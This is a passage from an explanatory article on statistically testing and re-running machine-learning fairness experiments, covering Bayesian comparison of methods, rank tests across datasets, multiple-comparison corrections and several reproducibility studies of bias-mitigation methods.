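These experiments measured error rates, which are averages over test examples. A signed fairness gap behaves similarly, but an absolute gap doesn't. When the true gap is zero, a correlation of 0.2 between signed gaps becomes one of about 0.04 between absolute gaps, so the correction may be too cautious. The upward bias of absolute gaps is a bigger problem, because it can differ between two equally fair methods, as in the earlier German Credit example with the Kamiran and Calders method. In a t-test, that difference would look like an improvement in fairness, and with enough data of the same kind it would be statistically significant. Researchers should therefore look at the signed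 gaps as well.

### A probability for each possible outcome

A t-test handles one measure at a time, but researchers use a fairness table to claim both that the gap is smaller and that accuracy is about the same. *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2023) proposed a Bayesian method that calculates the probability of each combination of outcomes.

It starts from each group's confusion matrix. In the first loan example, group b had 18 true positives, 12 false negatives, 7 false positives and 63 true negatives. The unknown quantities are the four shares these counts would have in the whole population. A Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty about a set of shares that add up to 1. If every combination of shares is equally likely beforehand, updating on the data amounts to adding one to each count, which gives Dirichlet(19, 13, 8, 64). The computer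 then repeats three steps many times:

1. Draw a set of shares for each group from its Dirichlet distribution.
2. Draw a new confusion matrix of the same size from those shares.
3. Calculate accuracy and the fairness gap from the new matrices.

Each repetition computes accuracy and fairness from the same matrices, so the method captures how the two vary together. For the loan classifier, the first step alone gives an equal opportunity gap of about 19 points with a standard deviation of 10. The second step adds the sampling error of a new test set and raises the standard deviation to about 15. The resulting probabilities therefore describe the gap on another test set of the same size, which is less certain than the true gap.

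Cross-validation needs an extra step because its K folds give correlated results. Barrainkua's team adds up the folds' confusion matrices and shrinks the total to an effective confusion matrix:

effective matrix = sum of the K matrices / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With ten folds and the common approximation ρ = 1/K, the divisor is 1.9, so the 190 people aged 25 or younger in German Credit count as 100 independent observations.

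Some methods are less stable than others, so the team estimates ρ separately for each method and group instead of using a single value. They split the data into halves, cross-validate on each half, and compare the difference between the two results with the same difference for an ordinary support vector machine (SVM). If a method's results have twice the variance of the SVM's, its effective matrix is half the size. For a dataset as small as German Credit, this takes ten extra rounds of cross-validation on half the data.

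To compare methods A and B, the researcher subtracts B's simulated results from A's. Differences of at most one point in both accuracy and the gap are too small to matter and fall in the region of practical equivalence. The shares of differences in the other regions give the probabilities that A wins, that B wins, or that each is better on one measure.

Two confusion matrices don't show whether the methods made their mistakes on the same people. The simulation treats the methods separately instead of pairing their results, so its probabilities are probably less decisive than they could be.

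### Ten thousand cross-validations of German Credit

Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2024) tested a revised version of the method in *Uncertainty Matters*. They ran ten-fold cross-validation on German Credit 10,000 times, each time with a different division into folds, and recorded which method won. They compared people aged 25 or younger with everyone else, using the equal opportunity gap as the fairness measure.

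One study compared Donini's method, the SVM with a fairness constraint, with a linear SVM followed by Hardt's postprocessing. Donini's method won in 83% of the cross-validations and postprocessing in 2%. A researcher who ran only one of those 2% would have published the wrong winner. On the least typical of these splits, the Bayesian method still gave Donini's method a 0.51 probability of winning and postprocessing only 0.17. With the usual ρ = 1/K, postprocessing was slightly ahead, 0.36 to 0.32, because that value understates how unstable postprocessing's results are.

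The team also compared Donini's method with Feldman's preprocessing. In 80% of the cross-validations, Feldman's method was more accurate and Donini's was fairer. In 4%, Feldman's was both more accurate and fairer. On an unlucky split of that kind, the Bayesian method estimated a 0.22 probability that Feldman's method was better on both measures.

The 10,000 results serve as the "ground truth" in this study, but they all come from the same 1,000 people. The 83% is how often Donini's method would win if someone reshuffled those people, not the probability that it would win with 1,000 new ones. For an ordinary SVM, a region meant to hold 95% of results held all 10,000. That region is too wide for describing how results vary with the folds, but it may be about right for new people.

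### Apparent winners with a probability of 0.3

The 2023 paper highlighted cases where a method looked better on both measures but had a low probability of actually being better. The 2024 paper repeated most of these comparisons. The table lists the method with the smaller gap first. Its results come from one test set for Adult and one ten-fold cross-validation for German Credit.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Gap | Probability that the first wins (2023) | Probability that the first wins (2024) |
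|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: linear SVM against nonlinear SVM with postprocessing | 80.5% and 80.5% | 5 and 14 points | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Adult: nonlinear SVM against Donini's method | 84% and 83% | 7 and 9 points | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Adult: Donini's method (linear) against linear SVM | 80.1% and 80.5% | 1 and 5 points | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| German Credit: Donini's method against nonlinear SVM with postprocessing | 73% and 71% | 5 and 11 points | 0.305 | Not repeated |
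| German Credit: Donini's method (linear) against linear SVM with postprocessing | 69% and 61% | 5 and 15 points | 0.23 | 0.91 |

The two papers define a win differently. In the 2023 paper, a method had to be better on both measures, and by more than a point on at least one. In the 2024 paper, it had to be better by more than a point on at least one measure and no more than a point worse on the other.

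For the first row, this explains the jump from 0.30 to 0.93. The 0.30 was low because the two methods had the same accuracy to the nearest tenth of a point, so even a method that was certainly fairer could easily fail to be better on both fairness and accuracy. The 2023 analysis also gave a probability of 0.69 that the linear SVM was fairer but less accurate. Adding the 0.30 probability that it was better on both gives a probability of about 99% that it was fairer.

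The new definition can't explain the last row. Even with no margin, Donini's method was better on both measures in 70% of the 10,000 cross-validations, far above the 0.23 from 2023. For the comparison with 0.305, the four probabilities in the paper add up to 1.11, which is impossible. The 2023 figures for German Credit are therefore weak evidence that published winners are unreliable, and the 2024 results are a better guide.

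The choice of margin can change how often a method wins outright. In the comparison between Feldman's and Donini's methods, Donini's won outright in 1% of the cross-validations with no margin, 15% with a margin of one point and 37% with a margin of two. Barrainkua and colleagues say the choice doesn't alter the main finding, and the most common outcome did stay the same. But a researcher who picked the margin after seeing the results could make an outright win look much more likely. Researchers should fix the margin in advance, based on what matters to the people affected.

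### Testing across several datasets

A corrected t-test on German Credit can at best show that a method is fairer on data like German Credit. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) tested 11 methods for private machine learning, which adds noise during training to protect the people in the data. The results were consistent with the published ones for all 11, but only 7 fully delivered their improvements in new settings, such as other datasets or models.

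To test whether an advantage carries over to other datasets, researchers treat each dataset as one observation. Gaps on Adult and German Credit have very different sizes and errors, so researchers often compare ranks instead of averages. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test does this for two methods. Suppose a new method reduces the gap by 0.5, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points on six datasets and increases it by 1 and 2.5 points on two others. The researcher ranks the eight changes by size, ignoring their signs. The two increases rank 2 and 5, which add up to 7. If there were no real difference between the methods, a rank sum of 7 or less in either direction would occur about 15% of the time, so the result isn't significant.

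Many fairness papers use five or fewer datasets, which is too few for this test to reach significance at the 5% level. Even if the new method wins on all five, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625.

For more than two methods, the Friedman test ranks all of them on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ more than chance would explain. If they do, the Nemenyi test gives the smallest convincing difference between two average ranks:

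critical difference = q × √( k(k + 1) / (6N) )

Here k is the number of methods, N the number of datasets, and q a constant from a table. For seven methods on seven datasets, as in the experiments of Ganesh and colleagues, q is 2.95 and the critical difference is 3.4 places. With the same seven methods on 14 datasets, it would be 2.4 places.

These tests assume that the datasets are independent and represent the ones a user might have, and neither is quite true in this field. Several of the census tasks draw on the same people, and using Adult twice, once with sex and once with race as the protected attribute, doesn't produce two independent datasets. Researchers mostly choose datasets because earlier papers used them. The Friedman test also uses ranks rather than the size of the differences, so a dataset where every method has a gap near zero counts as much as any other.

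### Many measures and many baselines

A paper that compares its method with seven baselines on three fairness measures makes 21 comparisons. If no method were really better and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 66%. The Bonferroni correction sets the limit for each p-value at 0.05/21, or 0.0024. In the example with ten splits and a standard deviation of 4 points, the mean difference would have to be almost 10 points, instead of 5.4, to be significant.

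Holm's method gives the same protection as the Bonferroni correction and finds more real differences. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Suppose four tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.02 and 0.30. The limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first three are significant. Under the Bonferroni correction, which uses a limit of 0.0125 for all four tests, only the first is significant.

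Whether a correction for multiple tests is necessary depends on the claim. If a paper claims that its method is fairer on at least one of three measures, each measure adds a chance of a false positive, so each test needs a stricter limit than the usual 5%. If it claims that the method is fairer on all three, every test has to succeed, so each can use the 5% limit. A correction also works only if it counts every comparison the researchers made, including those with settings or datasets left out of the paper.

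### Significant gains and useful gains

Statistical significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gain. With 320,000 test rows from ACSIncome, the standard error of an equal opportunity gap is about 0.14 percentage points, so a half-point improvement between two finished models would be significant. For a lender, that improvement could mean one more approval for every 200 qualified women. On German Credit, a 5-point improvement could matter a great deal to applicants and still not be significant under the corrected test.

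In the ten-split example, the corrected 95% confidence interval runs from −2.4 to 8.4 points. The new method could be slightly less fair than the baseline or much fairer, so we can't conclude that the two are equally fair. For that, the whole interval would have to lie inside the region of practical equivalence.

The same applies to the common claim that a method improves fairness without losing accuracy. Suppose accuracy changes by −0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to +1. The loss isn't significant, but the interval includes losses of up to 2 points. If the lender can accept a loss of at most one point, the data don't show that the method stays within that limit.

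Bao and Bindschaedler combine paired t-tests with Cohen's d, which divides a difference by its standard deviation. In the ten-split example, dividing by the standard deviation of the paired differences gives 3/4, or 0.75. Running more splits doesn't in itself increase d. But d measures the gain relative to the noise, so a gain that hardly any applicant would notice can still have a large d. For example, an improvement of 0.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.1 would have a d of 2.

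## How often reported fairness gains survive re-running

Nobody has measured how often published fairness gains across the field hold up when the experiments are re-run. That would require a random sample of papers and a single definition of success. Existing studies mostly re-ran methods whose code was easy to obtain, and they define success differently.

### Four ways to re-run an experiment

Suppose a paper reports a fairness gap of 9 points for the baseline and 6 for the new method. If another team runs the same code on the same split with the same seed and also gets 9 and 6, the code does produce the published numbers. This check catches missing steps and copying errors, but a gain that came from a lucky seed would also pass.

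The team can then change only the seed to see whether the gain depended on one training run. They can change the split or use another dataset to see whether it depended on the people who happened to be in the test set. They can also tune the baseline as carefully as the new method. If the baseline's gap then falls to 6 points, the published numbers were correct, but the gain came from unequal tuning.

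Most of the evidence comes from five studies. *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (Qian, Pham and colleagues, 2021) trained the same models repeatedly with the same seed. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) ran 17 methods on new random splits. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) retrained ordinary models many times to see how much unfairness there was to remove. *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Boratto, Fenu and colleagues, 2022) re-ran methods for fair recommendation and tuned the models both with and without mitigation. *Reproducibility Study Of Learning Fair Graph Representations Via Automated Data Augmentations* (Nijdam, Sprott and colleagues, 2024) re-ran a single method for network data.

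| Study | What changed between runs | What the study counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Nothing (same code, seed and split) | 154 comparisons of a method with its baseline | 103 significant gains |
| Qian and colleagues | Nothing | The same 154 comparisons | In 14, one run could show a gain where the average showed a loss |
| Chen and colleagues | Split and seed | 938 combinations of method, task and base model | Significant gains in 46%, averaged over four measures |
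| Chen and colleagues | Split and seed | 17 methods | 7 had significant gains in more than half of their scenarios |
| Cooper and colleagues | Training rows and split | 16 combinations of dataset and groups, without mitigation | Reported error rates nearly equal in almost all |
| Boratto and colleagues | Data, split and tuning | 92 comparisons of a model with and without mitigation | 40 smaller gaps |
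| Nijdam and colleagues | Seeding and length of training | 3 claims about one method | 2 held, 1 held in part |

These results can't be averaged into one survival rate because they are measured in different units, namely comparisons, methods and claims. Only the last row is based on the claims of a particular paper.

### Papers with working code

Qian and colleagues searched 24,186 papers from seven AI and computer vision conferences between 2016 and 2020 and found 32 on the fairness of deep learning classifiers. Only 4 of the 32 came with a working replication package, and only 11 of the 32 (34.4%) used several training runs to evaluate their approach.

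Boratto and colleagues looked for the code of 15 methods that make recommender systems fairer to their users. They searched the papers and the web, wrote to the authors, and got 8 of the methods to run. They call these 8 reproducible, meaning only that the code worked on other data after small changes. Just 2 of the 8 had papers that linked to complete code. For the other 6, the original researchers sent the code later, shared it at a tutorial or filled in missing parts.

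Both counts cover papers from before 2022, so they may understate how much code is available now. A gain can be real even if the code is missing. But researchers whose code still works years later may also be more careful in other ways, so gains from methods that others can re-run may be more reliable than the rest.

In *Reproducibility Companion Paper*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) re-ran their earlier method for fair recommendation and described the prepared data, code and settings in detail. This helps others check the numbers, but teams that repeat their own experiments usually keep the same data and baselines. Other re-runs examine a whole problem. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) lists one from 2025 on fairness toward products recommended in bundles.

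### Sixteen runs with the same seed

Qian and colleagues used the four working packages to train image classifiers with 22 mitigation methods and five baselines. They ran each method and baseline 16 times with the same data, split, settings and seed, which produced 432 models, and measured each model's fairness in seven ways. The 16 runs could differ only because of effects that a seed doesn't control, such as rounding.

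The largest overall difference across runs was 12.6 points, for a method applied to photographs of celebrities, where the demographic parity gap ranged from 27.3 to 39.9 points. For an ordinary model on another dataset, the gap varied by less than 0.1 points. Smaller differences can still matter when there is a fixed limit. On a version of disparate impact where zero is fair, one model scored 17.9% in one run and 20.4% in another, on either side of the 20% threshold used in a US legal case.

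Comparing 22 methods with their baselines on seven measures gives 154 comparisons. In 120 of them, the method's 16 results didn't overlap with the baseline's, so any single pair of runs would have shown correctly which was fairer. In 14, the method was less fair than the baseline on average, but a single pair of runs could have made it look fairer. One of these 14 involved gradient reversal, which trains a network to hide group membership. Its bias amplification, or how much a model exaggerates links between groups and labels, averaged 8.7%, compared with 7.4% for the baseline. Yet in one pair of runs, it scored 6.1% and the baseline 7.8%.

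The 14 comparisons are 9.1% of the total, but this isn't the chance that a paper that runs each method once reports a false gain. Gradient reversal's results had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and the baseline's varied less. If both were normally distributed, a random pair of runs would show the worse method ahead about one time in five. Across all 154 comparisons, the chance of a false gain from rounding alone was therefore well below 9.1%.

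The method reduced unfairness significantly in 103 comparisons (67%). By Cohen's d, 96 of these gains were "huge", which usually means a d of at least 2. But the only noise came from repeating a run with the same seed, so an improvement of 0.2 points would count as huge where the gap varied by less than 0.1 points.

Of the 103 fairness gains, 70 had at least one drawback. Accuracy fell in 54 cases, the fairness gap became more variable in 36, and accuracy became more variable in 15, with some overlap. On a poster about the study, Qian and colleagues report lower accuracy in 105 of all 154 comparisons. A model's accuracy doesn't depend on the fairness measure, so each method is counted once per measure, and the 105 comparisons correspond to 15 methods.

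Together, the two counts show that the benefits were concentrated in a few methods. Accuracy did not fall in 49 of the 154 comparisons, and all 49 were fairness gains. They came from seven methods, which improved all seven fairness measures with no significant loss of accuracy. The other 15 methods lost accuracy and improved fairness in only 54 of their 105 comparisons. None of those 15 reduced bias amplification.

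Every run of a method used the same split and data order, so a gain that depended on either would still be among the 103. The 67% therefore probably overestimates the share of gains that would hold with new seeds or new people.

### New seeds for language models

Re-running an experiment with new random seeds can confirm a real effect as well as expose a false one. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2022) trained the language model BERT from scratch 25 times, changing the seed each time to vary the initial weights and the order of the data. They used the models to study gender bias in coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Having many models let them measure effects that a researcher with only one might have missed.

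In *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) fine-tuned models on hospital records. Seeds that gave similar overall performance gave substantially different results for individual patient groups. Choosing models for both high performance and small disparities brought no statistically significant improvement, as one would expect if the fairest-looking seeds looked fair mostly by chance. However, few patients both belonged to a minority group and had one of the rarer conditions, so the study could have missed a real improvement.

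### New splits for 17 methods

Chen and colleagues tested 12 mitigation methods, three of them in several versions, for a total of 17. They defined eight tasks on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank Marketing and the MEPS medical survey, and used seven base models, including logistic regression, random forests and four neural networks. One method ran on only six tasks, which left 938 combinations of method, task and model. They trained each combination on 50 random 70/30 splits and compared the results with those of 50 models trained without mitigation.

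| Fairness measure | Share of combinations with a significant gain |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 59% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 52% |
| Average odds difference | 50% |
| Difference in overall error rate | 24% |

The average is 46%. The methods mostly pursue other goals than equal overall error rates, and without that measure the average is 54%.

Seven of the 17 methods improved fairness significantly in more than half of their scenarios, where a scenario is one combination of task, base model and fairness measure. Learned fair representations (LFR) did so most often, in 71% of scenarios. But LFR also greatly reduced predictive performance in 89% of cases, and a classifier that has lost most of its useful information will often treat groups alike. Reweighting, which gives training examples different weights depending on their group and label, was also among the seven. It reduced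 performance significantly in only 27% of cases, so its gains are more useful.

How well a method does also depends on whether researchers measure the kind of fairness it targets. One version of reject option classification is designed for demographic parity. It was worse than the ordinary model on both accuracy and demographic parity in 1.3% of runs, but worse on both accuracy and average odds difference in 22.6%.

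Chen and colleagues also report that mitigation made both fairness and performance worse in 25% of cases. This is weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because they compared single runs with the average result of the ordinary model. A method with no effect would score worse than that average about half of the time on each measure, and about a quarter of the time on both if the two measures varied independently. The differences between methods are more informative. Reweighting made both measures worse in 12% of cases, the lowest rate, while one version of calibrated equalized odds did so in 68%, the highest.

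The 46% may overestimate how often such gains would hold for new people, because the team used a Mann–Whitney test, which ignores the overlap between splits. With 50 splits, even small differences can become statistically significant. The figure could instead be an underestimate, because the conventional base models had default settings and tuning might have helped some mitigation methods.

A method's failure in this study doesn't contradict the paper that introduced it, which may have used different data and a different measure. Optimized preprocessing, which changes both attributes and labels, had the best trade-off in 77% of scenarios on COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute, but never on Adult or German Credit. A paper that tested it only on COMPAS could have reported an accurate result that doesn't hold on other datasets.

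### Whether the baseline was unfair to begin with

A gain can also disappear because the baseline was not consistently unfair. If an ordinary model is unfair only on some training samples, a mitigation method may seem to help only because the baseline was trained on one of those samples. Cooper and colleagues argue that this is common.

They split each dataset into training and test parts and drew 101 bootstrap samples from the training part. They trained one model on each sample, then tested all 101 on the same people. For each person, they calculated self-consistency, the probability that two randomly chosen models make the same prediction:

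self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

B is the number of models, B₁ the number that predict the positive class and B₀ the number that predict the negative class. Self-consistency is 1 if all models agree and about 0.5 if they are evenly divided. On COMPAS with random forests, it was below 0.7 for about half of the test set. For nearly a quarter of the test set it was close to 0.5, so those predictions depended almost entirely on the choice of training sample.

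Cooper and colleagues then combined the models into an ensemble that takes a majority vote but abstains if self-consistency is below 0.75. With 101 models, at least 87 have to agree. Because this can leave many people without a prediction, they also built "super ensembles", which abstain much less often. In these, each of the 101 voters is a majority vote of up to 51 models.

Cooper and colleagues studied 16 combinations of dataset and groups, including COMPAS, German Credit, recent census data and home mortgage applications. They conclude that error rates were nearly equal between groups in almost all of them before any mitigation, and that much of the unfairness in earlier papers came from relying on a few unstable models.

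### Problems with the near-equality result

The conclusion depends on an unusual way of calculating error rates. In Cooper and colleagues' tables, each group's false positive and false negative rates add up to its total error rate. For white defendants in COMPAS, they are 12.6% and 20.7%, and the total is 33.2%. Under the usual definitions, they would add up to more than the total, because each is a share of only part of the group. The reported rates must therefore be shares of the whole group.

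The usual rates can be calculated from the same tables. The models predicted rearrest for 30.8% of white defendants. Subtracting the 12.6% who were false positives leaves 18.2% true positives, and adding the 20.7% who were false negatives gives the 38.9% who were rearrested. The true positive rate is 18.2/38.9, or 47%, compared with 63% for all other defendants. The next table shows the same calculation for ordinary logistic regression, averaged over many models, with all differences in percentage points.

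| Dataset and groups | Reported difference in false positives | Usual false positive rate gap | Reported difference in false negatives | Usual true positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 2.1 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 15.8 |
| Adult, sex | 4.7 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Taiwan Credit, sex | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| ACSIncome (California), race | 0.6 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Mortgages (New York), ethnicity | 0.8 | 14.5 | 2.2 | 3.8 |

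For Adult, the calculation implies that 11% of women and 32% of men are high earners, which matches the known shares and supports this reading of the tables. Only Taiwan Credit is close to equal by the usual definitions. The gap on COMPAS is similar to the 13 points that Donini and colleagues measured for a baseline tuned for accuracy. The mortgage data have 244,107 rows, so sampling error can't explain a gap of 14.5 points. Averaging many models doesn't remove the gaps. On COMPAS, the super ensemble of logistic regressions still has a true positive rate gap of about 18 points.

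Abstention also complicates comparisons because it changes who is measured. On COMPAS, the simple ensemble of random forests abstained for 54% of people. Among those it classified, the demographic parity gap was 24.3 points, compared with 13.0 when individual models classified everyone. On German Credit, the ensemble of decision trees abstained for 65% of applicants, then classified 99.6% of the remaining women and 97.7% of the remaining men as good risks. Error rates for these women and men were nearly equal, but mainly because the ensemble classified only the easy cases, and a bank would still have to decide about the other applicants.

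On Adult, the simple ensemble of random forests abstained more often for men (28%) than for women (11%). Cooper and colleagues count Adult as one of two exceptions to near-equality. With logistic regression, the error rate was 19.1% for men and 7.8% for women, and neither kind of ensemble changed this difference by more than half a percentage point.

Their evidence on instability is stronger, especially for German Credit. For each type of base model, they trained 1,010 individual models on ten splits of this dataset, plus 51,510 for the super ensembles. Even so, the share of women whom the logistic regression super ensemble wrongly classified as good risks had a standard deviation of 7.8 points across the splits. For women in the California income data, it was 0.1 points. Training more models can't solve this variation because each test set still contains few women.

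### Fair recommendation under a common protocol

Boratto and colleagues ran their eight working methods on film ratings from 6,040 people and music listening data from 268. For every recommendation model, they searched for good settings both with and without mitigation. One of their fairness measures was the difference in recommendation quality between men and women, or between younger and older users.

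Their tables contain 92 comparisons on this measure. The gap shrank in 40, stayed the same to three decimal places in 4 and grew in 48. For the music data with age groups, the gap shrank in only 1 of 23 comparisons. The team used one split per dataset, so many of the smaller changes could be noise in either direction.

Much of the failure comes from judging methods by goals they didn't have. Two of the three versions of Kamishima's recommendation method made the predicted film ratings of men and women more alike, as intended, but increased the difference in accuracy between the two groups. Three of the eight methods aimed to give men and women recommendations of equal quality. These three reduced the gap in 16 of 26 comparisons between men and women, left it unchanged in 3 and increased it in 7.

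The two largest reductions in the study may be due more to poorly fitted baselines than to mitigation. On the music data, two untreated models had gaps between men and women of 0.151 and 0.145 on a five-point rating scale. Their typical prediction errors were 1.61 and 1.49, while those of all the other untreated models were between 1.15 and 1.26. With mitigation, the gaps fell to 0.038 and 0.029, and the errors fell to 1.28 and 1.19. Mitigation seems to have brought two badly fitted models close to the accuracy of the others. These baselines had already gone through a grid search, but better-fitted ones might have had much smaller gaps to begin with.

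### A graph method and its rivals

Graph learning uses connections between people, such as friendships in a social network, to make predictions about them. The Graphair method alters both the connections and the personal attributes to stop a second neural network from predicting a person's group. Nijdam and colleagues re-ran Graphair on the original three datasets, using code from a public library.

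A reproduction study of Graphair confirmed two of the original claims: that changing a graph's connections and changing its attributes both help reduce bias, and that Graphair can produce fairer graphs automatically. The study only partly confirmed that Graphair consistently outperforms its rivals.

| Dataset | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, re-run | Demographic parity gap, original | Demographic parity gap, re-run |
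|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA players | 69.4% | 68.5% | 2.6 points | 1.3 points |
| Pokec-n (social network) | 67.4% | 65.8% | 2.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Pokec-z (social network) | 68.2% | 65.2% | 2.1 points | 1.3 points |

In the re-run, Graphair's demographic parity gaps were even smaller than in the original paper, but its accuracy was lower. On both social networks, it was now less accurate than all seven competing methods, so its smaller gap no longer made it clearly better. The re-run may simply have reached another point on the same trade-off curve between accuracy and fairness.

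The re-run also differed from the original experiment. The original paper reported 500 epochs of training on the social networks, but its authors advised using 10,000. Nijdam and colleagues also corrected the original code, which left some random operations without a seed. They copied the competing methods' results from the original paper, so this part of the study can't show whether better tuning would have improved those methods.

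They did tune two competing methods themselves on a new task, predicting which scientific papers cite each other. Graphair had a better trade-off by one fairness measure and a similar one by the other. This is stronger evidence for Graphair than the copied comparison, although it is for a different task.

Reproducibility studies often report how many of a paper's claims hold, but the claims can differ greatly in importance. *Reproducibility study of FairAC* (2024) examines a method that fills in missing attributes in a graph. The claims it tests include that the method suits many tasks and that adversarial training is necessary for better group fairness. Confirming that adversarial training helps would not show whether the method is fairer than its rivals.

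### Gains against well-tuned rivals

The evidence on equal tuning comes mainly from new comparisons rather than repetitions of old ones. Cruz and Hardt found that postprocessing matched or beat every other method in all 11 scenarios, and Ganesh and colleagues found that several methods performed about equally well after tuning. Many published advantages would probably shrink if all methods were tuned equally, but neither team re-ran a set of published comparisons with tuned baselines to count how many gains remained.

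Bao and Bindschaedler counted how many of 11 methods for private machine learning fully kept their advantage in new settings. Fair machine learning has no equivalent count. Re-running a sample of 50 published gains would give a rough estimate. If 30 of them survived, the survival rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 74%.
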